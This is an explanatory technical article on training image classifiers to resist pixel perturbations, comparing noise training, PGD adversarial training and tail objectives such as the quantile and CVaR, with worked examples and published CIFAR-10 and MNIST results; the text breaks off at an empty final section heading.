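# Training on the tail of a perturbation loss distribution: quantile, CVaR and tilted objectives for robust classifiers

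## Training on the average, the worst and the tail of perturbed losses

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but someone with access to the network can usually get a wrong label by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Random changes of the same size do much less harm. A developer who wants a more robust network can train it on random perturbations or on the most harmful ones an algorithm can find. Training on random perturbations takes little extra computing but leaves the network open to attack. Training on worst-case perturbations makes attacks harder, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and takes several times as much computing. In the early 2020s, several groups proposed a compromise between the two, which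 is to train on the tail, such as the worst 1% or 5% of random perturbations.

### Classifier, loss and perturbations

Each input x has a correct label y. In CIFAR-10, a common test bed, the inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so x is a list of d = 3,072 numbers. A network with parameters θ computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z₁₀, and its prediction h(x) is the class with the largest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L_\theta(x,y) = -\log p_y$, which is about 0.1 when the correct class has probability 0.90, 1.0 when it has probability 0.37, and 4.0 when it has probability 0.018. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training images by taking small steps in θ against the gradient.

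The perturbation set Δ contains every allowed change δ. The standard choice on CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value move by at most ε = 8/255 of its range. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses this limit, following the convention that a perturbation should be too small to change the true label. The perturbation distribution r assigns probabilities to the members of Δ. Most work takes r to be uniform, which means drawing each pixel's change independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.

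### Three objectives

Hold one image fixed and let δ vary, and the loss L(x+δ, y) becomes a random quantity with a distribution of its own. The three kinds of training differ in how they boil this distribution down to one number. Noise training takes its mean:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training takes the maximum, and has no use for r:

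$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

A tail objective takes some statistic $\mathcal{R}_\rho$ of the upper end of the distribution:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathcal{R}_\rho\big(L_\theta(x+\delta,y);\ \delta\sim r\big)\Big]$$

The tolerance ρ is the share of random perturbations on which the developer accepts failure. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets $\mathcal{R}_\rho$ to the loss level that at most a share ρ of perturbations exceed. It trains on a surrogate for this level, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages the loss over the worst ρ share of perturbations. Others use a tilted loss, which weights high losses exponentially and has a different parameter in place of ρ. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for robustness to random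 perturbations, writes all of these objectives in the general form above, with the plain mean as a special case.

All three objectives average over images in the same way. The tail is taken over the perturbations of each image, so these objectives do not single out the hardest images in the dataset.

Suppose an input has ten equally likely perturbations. Eight give a loss of 0.1, one gives 1.0 and one gives 4.0. The mean loss is 0.58 and the maximum is 4.0. At small tolerances, the tail objectives take values from 0.58 to 4.0, depending on the statistic and its setting. The choice of objective determines how much each perturbation contributes to the parameter update. The mean gives each perturbation's gradient a weight of one tenth, while the maximum uses only the gradient from the perturbation with loss 4.0.

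### What is wrong with the average

Noise training takes little compute because one random draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the mean loss, but random draws rarely resemble attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear score w·x, which a perturbation δ changes by w·δ. An attacker who knows w sets every component of δ to ε with the sign of the matching weight, so all the changes add up. If there are d inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmd. With zero-mean random noise, the expected change is zero and the contributions mostly cancel. For 3,072 inputs, weights of equal magnitude and independent noise drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε], the standard deviation of the random change is 96 times smaller than the change the attacker causes.

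They also ran the experiment on MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient to each pixel. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. A comparable network misclassified 90.4% after training with uniform noise, and 86.2% after training with a random +ε or −ε on each pixel. Training on the attacked digits reduced the error to 17.9%. Noise training has not done better against attacks in later work. On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained network in PRBench kept 94.2% clean accuracy but had 0.0% accuracy against the benchmark's strongest attack.

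Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as mining for hard examples among the noisy inputs. Tail objectives do this fairly literally, by sampling random perturbations and emphasizing those with high losses.

### What is wrong with the worst case

The now-standard version of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each training image the procedure starts at a random point of the allowed region and repeats the step

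$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_\theta(x^t,y)\big)$$

Each pixel moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π clips the result back into the allowed region. This loop is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the most common attack for testing. Training then takes an ordinary parameter step on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, within a budget of 8/255.

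PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss is not concave in the pixels. The evidence that it gets close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

Training with PGD takes longer than ordinary training because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass. With seven steps, each update takes about eight passes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues, who used ten steps, measured 30 seconds per epoch (one run through the training data), compared with 3 seconds for ordinary or noise training.

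The second drawback of adversarial training is lower clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3% on those images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some drop in clean accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a problem with labels +1 and −1, in which one input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others each lean very slightly towards it. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can shift every feature by twice that slight lean can make all the weak features lean against the label. Any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack, even with more data.

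This may not hold for photographs, since the problem was built to have the property. On real datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when they used all the training data, but sometimes raised it when they used few examples, most visibly on MNIST.

### Asking for most instead of all

The case Robey and colleagues make for the middle ground is that a few rare perturbations account for most of the cost of worst-case training, so a developer who gives up on those should get most of the accuracy back. Operations researchers made the same kind of bargain decades earlier. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, studied planning under uncertainty, and Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, described a method that permits violations of a constraint up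 to a stated probability. A planner who must meet demand in every conceivable circumstance may face an absurd bill, while meeting it with probability 99% may be affordable. The classifier version replaces "correct for every δ in Δ" with

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]\ \ge\ 1-\rho$$

Computer scientists use a related idea. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, runs quickly in practice, although contrived inputs can make it very slow. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) explained this gap by showing that, even for the worst input, the expected running time grows only polynomially once a little random noise is added.

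The analogy with planning for demand holds as long as the perturbation is chosen at random. An attacker searches for perturbations that the network gets wrong, and may be able to find one even if they make up only 1% of Δ.

### Attacks, and networks that only look robust

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class t. They minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x+δ), where f is the largest other logit minus the logit of t, or zero once t has the largest logit, and choose the constant c by binary search. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. In benchmark tables, as in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, "C&W" often means PGD with a fixed budget, run on the logit gap instead of the cross-entropy.

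The choice of loss matters because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant changes none of the network's decisions but pushes p_y towards 1, which leaves PGD without a usable gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

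This is an instance of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker, although harmful perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one major conference relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on it, kept 47% accuracy.

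Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack that only queries the network beats one with full access to it, an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than many later papers assumed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs miss some cases and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

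Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove guesswork from robustness testing. It runs four attacks in a row, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a logit-gap loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third looks for minimal perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only queries, without gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and it can still overestimate robustness. One model on RobustBench had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but rerunning Square Attack with 30 random restarts cut that to 7.4%.

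### Four kinds of accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has searched Δ for a harmful perturbation. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists, so measured adversarial accuracy depends on the attack and is an upper bound on the true value. Computing the true value exactly is intractable in general.

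*Noise accuracy*, which some papers call probabilistic robustness (PR), is the probability that the network classifies an image correctly under a random perturbation drawn from r, averaged over images. *Quantile accuracy*, written ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations.

These measures score the toy input differently. In a ten-class problem, a loss of 4.0 means a wrong answer, because the correct class has probability 0.018 and some other class must have more. A loss of 0.1 means a right answer. A loss of 1.0 is possible with either, so suppose the answer is right. The input then contributes 0.9 to noise accuracy, passes ProbAcc(0.1) and fails ProbAcc(0.05). It also fails under any attack that finds the one bad perturbation.

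Researchers have to estimate the two random measures by sampling. Zhang and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per test image, so an image passes ProbAcc(0.01) if the network misclassifies at most one of them. This test is imprecise near the threshold because an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

Papers also use different denominators. Robey and colleagues compute quantile accuracy over all test images, while Zhang and colleagues compute both quantile accuracy and noise accuracy over only the images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly when clean, and 8,100 correctly on at least 99% of perturbations. Its ProbAcc(0.01) is 81% by the first convention and 90% by the second. The first convention penalizes a training method for sacrificing clean accuracy and the second largely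 does not, so the choice of convention can change how noise training, adversarial training and tail objectives rank.

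## The quantile objective and its CVaR surrogate

Probabilistically robust learning starts from a count of wrong answers. For an image x with label y, let

$$q(x)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

be the failure probability, the share of random perturbations that the network misclassifies. Robey and colleagues count an image as an error only if its failure probability exceeds the tolerance:

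$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[q(x)>\rho\big]\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The expectation equals one minus ProbAcc(ρ) over all images, so it is the natural target for a developer who cares about quantile accuracy. In the running example (eight losses of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 4.0), the failure probability is 0.1 because only the perturbation with loss 4.0 produces a wrong label.

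Gradient descent makes no progress on this objective because a tiny change in θ almost never flips a prediction, so the count stays constant and its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Clean errors present the same problem in ordinary training, which uses cross-entropy instead, and the tail version needs a similar substitute.

### The quantile of the loss

The largest loss over Δ is the smallest number t that satisfies L(x+δ, y) ≤ t for every δ. Robey and colleagues keep this description but let a share ρ of the perturbations violate the inequality:

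$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}\ L=\inf\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim r}[L_\theta(x+\delta,y)>u]\le\rho\big\}$$

They call it the ρ-essential supremum. It is also known as value-at-risk in finance and the (1 − ρ)-quantile in statistics. For a loss that is 1 on wrong answers and 0 on right ones, it reduces to the count above. In the running example, exactly 20% of the perturbations have a loss above 0.1, so at ρ = 0.2 the ρ-ess sup is 0.1. At ρ = 0.1 it is 1.0, and at ρ = 0.05 it is 4.0.

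Robey and colleagues also write the condition with a strict inequality, as P[L ≤ u] > 1 − ρ. The two forms give the same value when losses are spread over a continuous range, but they differ in the running example at ρ = 0.2. Exactly 80% of the perturbations there have a loss of at most 0.1, and the strict form requires more than 80%, so it gives 1.0. The non-strict form matches ProbAcc(ρ), under which an image passes when exactly a share ρ of its perturbations fail.

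As ρ shrinks towards zero, the ρ-ess sup rises towards the worst-case loss. At ρ = 1/2 it is the median loss, which can differ from the mean loss that noise training minimizes. In the running example, the ten perturbations are equally likely, yet their median loss is 0.1 and their mean loss is 0.58. Robey and colleagues say that ρ = 1/2 recovers noise training if the perturbation distribution is symmetric, because its mean and median then coincide. But their argument needs the losses to be symmetrically distributed, which symmetric perturbations do not guarantee.

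The quantile is hard to train on because its gradient comes only from perturbations at the threshold and its value doesn't depend on how large the losses above the threshold are. In the running example at ρ = 0.2, the network already classifies those perturbations correctly with probability 0.90. The quantile would stay at 0.1 even if the worst loss rose from 4.0 to 400, so its gradient contains no information about the one perturbation that fails.

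The quantile is also not convex in the losses. Suppose two networks each have a loss of 4 on two of the ten perturbations and 0 on the rest, and the two pairs don't overlap. At ρ = 0.2, both networks have a quantile of 0. Averaging their losses on each perturbation gives a loss of 2 on four of the ten, so the quantile of the averaged losses is 2. If the quantile were convex, it would be at most 0, the average of the two networks' quantiles.

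### Averaging the tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) replaces the quantile, which is the loss at the edge of the tail, with the average loss over the tail. At ρ = 0.2 in the running example, it is the mean of the two worst losses, (1.0 + 4.0)/2 = 2.5. Every loss in the tail is at least as large as the quantile, so CVaR is an upper bound on the ρ-ess sup, and reducing CVaR lowers that bound. Robey and colleagues cite a 2007 result of Nemirovski and Shapiro that it is the tightest convex upper bound. In the example with two networks, CVaR is 4 for each network and 2 for their average, which is consistent with convexity.

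What makes CVaR practical is a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for portfolio management:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[(L_\theta(x+\delta,y)-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and α is a threshold on the loss. At ρ = 0.2, the expression in the running example equals 2.9 for α = 0, 2.5 for both α = 0.1 and α = 1.0, and 3.0 for α = 2.0. Its slope in α is 1 − P[L > α]/ρ, which is negative when more than a share ρ of the losses lie above α, zero when the share is exactly ρ, and positive when it is smaller. Between 0.1 and 1.0, exactly two losses in ten lie above α, so the expression is flat and any threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 is optimal. The ends of this range are the values that the non-strict and strict definitions of the quantile gave.

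Many papers instead define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the quantile, which can give the wrong value when losses tie. In the running example at ρ = 0.2, the quantile is 0.1 and every perturbation has a loss of at least 0.1, so the conditional average is the plain mean, 0.58. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the threshold formula needs no continuity assumption. It also handles tolerances that include only part of a tie. At ρ = 0.15, the tail contains the whole perturbation with loss 4.0 and half of the one with loss 1.0, and the formula gives 3.0.

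| Tolerance ρ | ρ-ess sup | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

At ρ = 1 CVaR is the mean loss, so it runs from the worst case to noise training, which the quantile does not.

CVaR is much stricter than the quantile at the same tolerance ρ. The tolerance was meant to let a developer give up on a few rare perturbations, and the quantile does not depend on how bad those perturbations are. The gradient of CVaR, however, comes entirely from the worst ρ share, which are the perturbations the developer meant to ignore. If the losses followed an exponential distribution, CVaR at ρ would equal the quantile at ρ/e, so averaging the worst 1% would give the loss that only 0.37% of perturbations exceed. A developer who wants the effect of a 1% tolerance may do better by setting ρ higher than 0.01 in the surrogate.

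### The training algorithm

The formula turns training into a joint minimisation over the network's parameters and one threshold α_j per image. The inner problem over α_j is one-dimensional and convex for any network, unlike the search over pixels in adversarial training. Robey and colleagues' algorithm processes each mini-batch of B images as follows.

1. For each image x_j, draw M perturbations δ₁, …, δ_M from r and compute the M losses. This takes only forward passes.
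2. Estimate the slope of the CVaR expression at the current threshold: $g_j = 1-\frac{1}{\rho M}\,\#\{k: L_\theta(x_j+\delta_k,y_j)\ge\alpha_j\}$.
3. Move the threshold against the slope: $\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j-\eta_\alpha g_j$. Repeat steps 1 to 3 T times with fresh perturbations.
4. Update θ with the gradient of $\frac{1}{\rho MB}\sum_{j,k}\big(L_\theta(x_j+\delta_k,y_j)-\alpha_j\big)_+$.

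In the last step, a perturbation whose loss is below its image's threshold contributes no gradient, so backpropagation runs only through the losses above the threshold. Each of these has a weight of 1/(ρM) within its image. When the threshold is optimal, about ρM losses exceed it, so the weights sum to about one.

The threshold loop can end before α reaches the right value. Suppose every sample reproduces the ten losses of the running example, with ρ = 0.2, a step size η_α of 1.0 and α starting at 0. All ten losses exceed the threshold, so the slope is 1 − 5 = −4 and α jumps to 4.0. Only one loss then reaches α, so the slope is 0.5 and α falls by 0.5 a step, reaching 1.0 after seven steps in total. If the loop ends after five steps, α is 2.0. The perturbation with loss 4.0 then enters the update with a weight of one half, but the one with loss 1.0, which should also have a weight of one half,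 gets none.

Sorting the M losses and averaging the largest ones would give the exact CVaR of the sample without a loop. The loop computes the threshold using T × M perturbations instead of M.

With M = 20 and T = 5, the loop alone uses 100 forward passes per image, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps uses eleven forward and eleven backward passes. Robey and colleagues say their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. By this count, that is plausible only for small T, where there are few forward passes and most losses need no backward pass.

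### Too few draws for a small tolerance

With M = 20 and ρ = 0.01, the expected number of samples from the worst 1% is 0.2, and 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) there are none. Each sampled loss above α lowers the slope of the objective in α by 1/(0.01 × 20) = 5, so the slope is at most −4 while any loss lies above α and +1 once none does. The minimum is therefore at the largest sampled loss, and the empirical CVaR equals that loss even when it is not from the worst 1%.

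The same happens for every ρ up to 1/M, which is 0.05 with 20 draws. Tolerances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 therefore all give the same objective, the largest loss among 20 random perturbations. On average, one perturbation in 21 has a higher loss than this maximum, so a nominal 1% tolerance behaves more like 5%.

The estimate is also too low on average. For example, if an image has a failure probability of exactly 1% and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, the true CVaR at ρ = 0.01 is 1, because the worst 1% consists entirely of failures. The estimate from 20 draws is 1 only if at least one draw is a failure, which happens 18% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.18.

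Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the error always has this sign. The sample's own best threshold fits that sample at least as well as the true threshold does, which makes the minimum too small in expectation. They worked with mini-batches of training examples, but the argument applies to any independent draws, including random perturbations of one image. For losses between 0 and B, they bounded the bias, up to a constant factor, by

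$$B\cdot\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho n}}\Big\}$$

where n is the number of draws. For ρ = 0.01 and n = 20 the minimum is 1, so the bound is the whole range of the loss and guarantees nothing. Bringing the square-root term down to 0.1 takes 10,000 draws. No better bound holds in general, since losses with only two values attain it up to a constant. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly near the threshold, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The variance of the gradient has a bound proportional to 1/(ρn).

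In practice, Levy and colleagues found the bias negligible even with batches as small as ten. But they trained linear models on digits and ImageNet photographs and took the tail over training examples, so their results are weak evidence about training a deep network on the worst 1% of perturbations around one image. They also proved that, for convex losses, any method that works from random draws needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ρ to reach a given accuracy. Moving from a 10% tail to a 1% tail therefore requires ten times as many evaluations.

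Mulumudi and colleagues dropped the assumption that losses are bounded and found a stronger dependence on ρ. If losses merely have finite variance, their bound on the estimation error is proportional to 1/(ρ√n), so halving ρ requires four times as many draws to keep the bound the same. They also traced part of the error to the threshold, which has to be estimated from the same data as the tail average. The running example has a mild version of this problem, since no loss lies between 0.1 and 1.0 and one more or one fewer bad draw can move the estimated quantile from one value to the other. When extreme losses are common enough, a single observation can reverse which of two models has the lower empirical CVaR, even if one is clearly better.

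*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) gives a gradient estimator that inherits the bias of the sample quantile but converges to the true gradient as the sample grows. Levy and colleagues tested a multi-level estimator, which combines a small batch with a random correction from a larger one. It has much less bias than plain mini-batches, but its variance was so high that mini-batches with well-chosen settings worked better.

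Importance sampling draws more often from the region where losses are high and reweights the results. In *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020), it came much closer to the optimal portfolio than plain sampling did. For images, it is hard to know where the high losses are.

Sampling may also help explain the unstable training that Robey and colleagues report at small ρ, for which they give no cause. With M = 20 and ρ = 0.01, the exact gradient of the empirical CVaR is the gradient of the largest loss, with a weight of one. The algorithm almost never produces that weight. If α_j ends up just below the largest loss, the weight is 5, and if α_j ends up at or above it, the image contributes nothing to the update. The threshold α_j also moves unevenly, up by 4 whenever one sample exceeds it and down by 1 whenever none does.

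### The settings in the experiments

Robey and colleagues report in their appendix that they compared M = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, found that more samples made the networks more robust, and used M = 20 throughout. They set the threshold step size to 1.0. They chose T from the same values as M and saw no significant gain beyond ten steps. They chose ρ by cross-validation from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0.

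Half of those values of ρ are 1 or greater, and a tolerance above 1 is meaningless as a share of perturbations. In the formula, ρ > 1 makes the slope in α positive everywhere, so the expression falls without limit as α falls. In the algorithm, α_j drops at every step until it is below every loss, and from then on all M perturbations enter the update equally with a total weight of 1/ρ. This is noise training with 20 draws per image and a smaller learning rate. At ρ = 1 the objective is exactly the mean loss.

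Robey and colleagues were somewhat surprised that larger ρ tended to give better quantile accuracy, and suggest that instability at small ρ may be the reason. The appendix does not give the value chosen for each dataset. If cross-validation picked a value of 1 or more, the corresponding result comes from training on the average loss over many noise draws, not on the tail. Robey and colleagues also present ρ as easier to interpret than the parameters of rival objectives. This is true for the quantile, where ρ = 0.01 leaves out the worst 1% of perturbations, but hardly true for a training setting that cross-validation may place anywhere between 0.01 and 4.

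### Wrong on the clean image, right on almost everything around it

The quantile objective can also be zero for a classifier that gets clean data wrong, and taking more samples would not fix this. *It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two data points in the plane, one red and one blue, each at the centre of a disc of allowed perturbations. A classifier divides the plane into a red and a blue region. Suppose the red region includes a thin spike that reaches into the blue point's disc and covers the blue point. If the spike takes up less than a share ρ of the disc, the blue point has an acceptable failure probability and a quantile loss of zero. The red point also has zero loss, so the classifier is a perfect solution of the original problem even though it gets half of the clean data wrong.

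The clean input does not affect the quantile objective because it is a single point of Δ, which has probability zero under a uniform distribution. In high dimensions, the region of ignored errors can be much larger than a thin spike. For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbations that change every pixel value by at most 99% of ε make up only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 10¹⁴, of the perturbation set. A classifier could be wrong on all of them and still satisfy any practical tolerance. A linear classifier that gets the centre of a symmetric region wrong also gets at least half of the region wrong, so this flaw requires a nonlinear decision boundary, which neural networks have.

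Switching from the quantile to CVaR does not help much. With the 0-1 loss, the CVaR formula reaches its minimum either at α = 0, where its value is q/ρ, or at α = 1, where its value is 1. So CVaR equals min{q/ρ, 1}, which rises linearly until q = ρ, whereas the quantile objective jumps from 0 to 1 there. A tiny region of errors around the clean image now increases the objective, but only by q/ρ, which is about 4 in 10¹² for q = 4 in 10¹⁴ and ρ = 0.01.

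### Adding the clean loss back

The repair of Bungert and colleagues is to take, for each image, the larger of the clean loss and the tail loss. An image then counts as an error if the network misclassifies it when clean or if more than a share ρ of its perturbations fail. The total splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[h(x)\neq y\big]+\mathbb{P}\big[h(x)=y\ \text{and}\ q(x)>\rho\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary error rate. The second counts images that the network classifies correctly but that lie so close to the decision boundary that more than a share ρ of their perturbations are misclassified. A classifier can lower this second term by having less boundary near the data. Adversarial training has the same decomposition, except that its second term counts correctly classified images with at least one misclassified perturbation.

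Bungert and colleagues made this interpretation precise for small perturbations. As the perturbation range ε shrinks to zero, the penalty divided by ε converges to the length of the boundary (its surface area in higher dimensions), with a weight that depends on how much data lies nearby. The penalty is largest for classifiers with ragged boundaries through dense regions of data. The spike in the two-point example no longer has zero loss, because the misclassified blue point contributes to the first term.

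For training with cross-entropy, the repaired loss for one image is

$$\max\big\{L_\theta(x,y),\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\big(L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\big)\big\}$$

After the threshold loop, the modified algorithm estimates CVaR from the sampled losses and compares it with the clean loss. If CVaR is larger, the update is the same as before. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the gradient of the clean loss alone. In the running example at ρ = 0.2, a clean loss of 3.0 would exceed the CVaR of 2.5, so the parameter step would use only the clean image.

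CVaR has a theoretical advantage over the quantile. Bungert and colleagues proved that a best classifier exists for both the original and the repaired problem when the ramp min{q/ρ, 1} replaces the step. For the step, they proved this only for classifiers whose outputs can take any value between 0 and 1. In their example of the difficulty, two points of opposite classes have overlapping discs, and each point has zero loss as long as no more than 90% of the overlap is assigned to the other class. Classifiers can therefore divide the overlap into ever finer stripes of the two classes and keep zero loss, but the limit of the stripes is a uniform half-and-half mixture, which is not a yes-or-no classifier.

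### Which versions connect standard and adversarial training

A main advantage claimed for the original method was that one parameter moves it from ordinary to worst-case performance. Bungert and colleagues checked whether this holds for the CVaR versions, using the 0-1 loss and allowing every possible classifier. They treated ρ as a free parameter that can exceed 1.

| CVaR objective | Lowest achievable value as ρ → 0 | Objective at ρ = 1 | Objective as ρ → ∞ |
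|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lowest possible error under attack | average error under noise | zero |
| Repaired | lowest possible error under attack | clean error, plus the noise errors of images that are right when clean | clean error |

The original objective connects adversarial training with noise training, and no value of ρ turns it into ordinary training. Robey and colleagues claim this connection for their algorithm, although elsewhere they describe balancing robustness against clean performance, which is a different endpoint. The repaired objective does reach ordinary training, but only in the limit of a parameter that no longer acts as a tolerance. The repaired version of the quantile objective already reaches it at ρ = 1, where no failure probability can exceed the tolerance and only the clean error remains.

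Agreement at the adversarial end is weaker than the table suggests, because the lowest achievable values converge but the classifiers that achieve them may not. Bungert and colleagues give an example with three data points on a line. The left and middle points have label 0 and carry 40% and 20% of the probability, and the right point has label 1 and carries the other 40%. The middle point is within ε of the left one, and its range of perturbations overlaps that of the right point. The best possible error under attack is 20%, which a classifier reaches by getting only the middle point wrong under attack.

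Another classifier outputs 1 throughout the right point's range and at the exact location of the middle point. In the limit ρ → 0, its error under either CVaR objective is also 20%, because random noise around the left point hits that location with probability zero. But an attacker can move the left point there, so the error under attack is 60%.

Bungert and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the perturbation distribution gives positive probability to the other data points within range. One such distribution draws half of the perturbations uniformly and the other half from nearby data. Standard practice is to use only uniform noise, which does not meet the condition for a finite dataset.

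### Results with the repaired loss

Bungert and colleagues tested the repair on MNIST with a small convolutional network and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They built on Robey and colleagues' code and used the same settings for the original and repaired losses, with M = 20 and T = 5. They computed quantile accuracy from 100 random perturbations per image. The CIFAR-10 figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

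| Training ρ | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, repaired | ProbAcc(0.01), original | ProbAcc(0.01), repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| 0.5 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 81.6 | 81.2 |

The modification makes little difference to clean accuracy. It raises it by 0.8 points at ρ = 0.5 and lowers it by 1.1 points at ρ = 0.01, and the table does not report variation between runs. On MNIST, clean accuracy differs by less than 0.1 points at every ρ. Bungert and colleagues reasonably conclude that the modification does not compromise accuracy.

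The training tolerance matters far more. Networks trained at ρ = 0.01 have the lowest accuracy at the 1% tolerance they were meant to meet, more than 11 points below those trained at ρ = 0.5. Such a poor result is expected with only 20 draws and agrees with what Robey and colleagues saw in their own sweep. For the MNIST run at ρ = 0.01, Bungert and colleagues used a threshold step of 0.1 instead of 1.0.

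They also looked for the flaw in trained networks. For every CIFAR-10 training and test image that a network misclassified, they drew 100 perturbations and counted how many the network classified correctly. The count was zero for the vast majority of these images, but high for some, up to nearly all 100, so the flaw does occur in practice. It also occurred with the repaired loss, and Bungert and colleagues found no strong evidence that the repair made it rarer. They attribute this to the sampling error in CVaR.

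Sampling error is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the repaired loss includes the exact clean loss, which is computed without sampling. Bungert and colleagues' proof that the repair removes such images applies to the exact best classifier in the limit ρ → 0, but a trained network is only an approximate solution at a positive ρ. The counts also don't establish that the original objective creates these images, because any classifier has some images barely on the wrong side of its boundary, and Bungert and colleagues report no counts for an ordinarily trained network.

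Later work has mostly kept the original form. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, restates the argument from the ρ-ess sup to CVaR. PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, lists four methods designed specifically for robustness to random perturbations, including the original CVaR method but not the repaired one.

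## Tilted losses, norms and worst-of-k sampling

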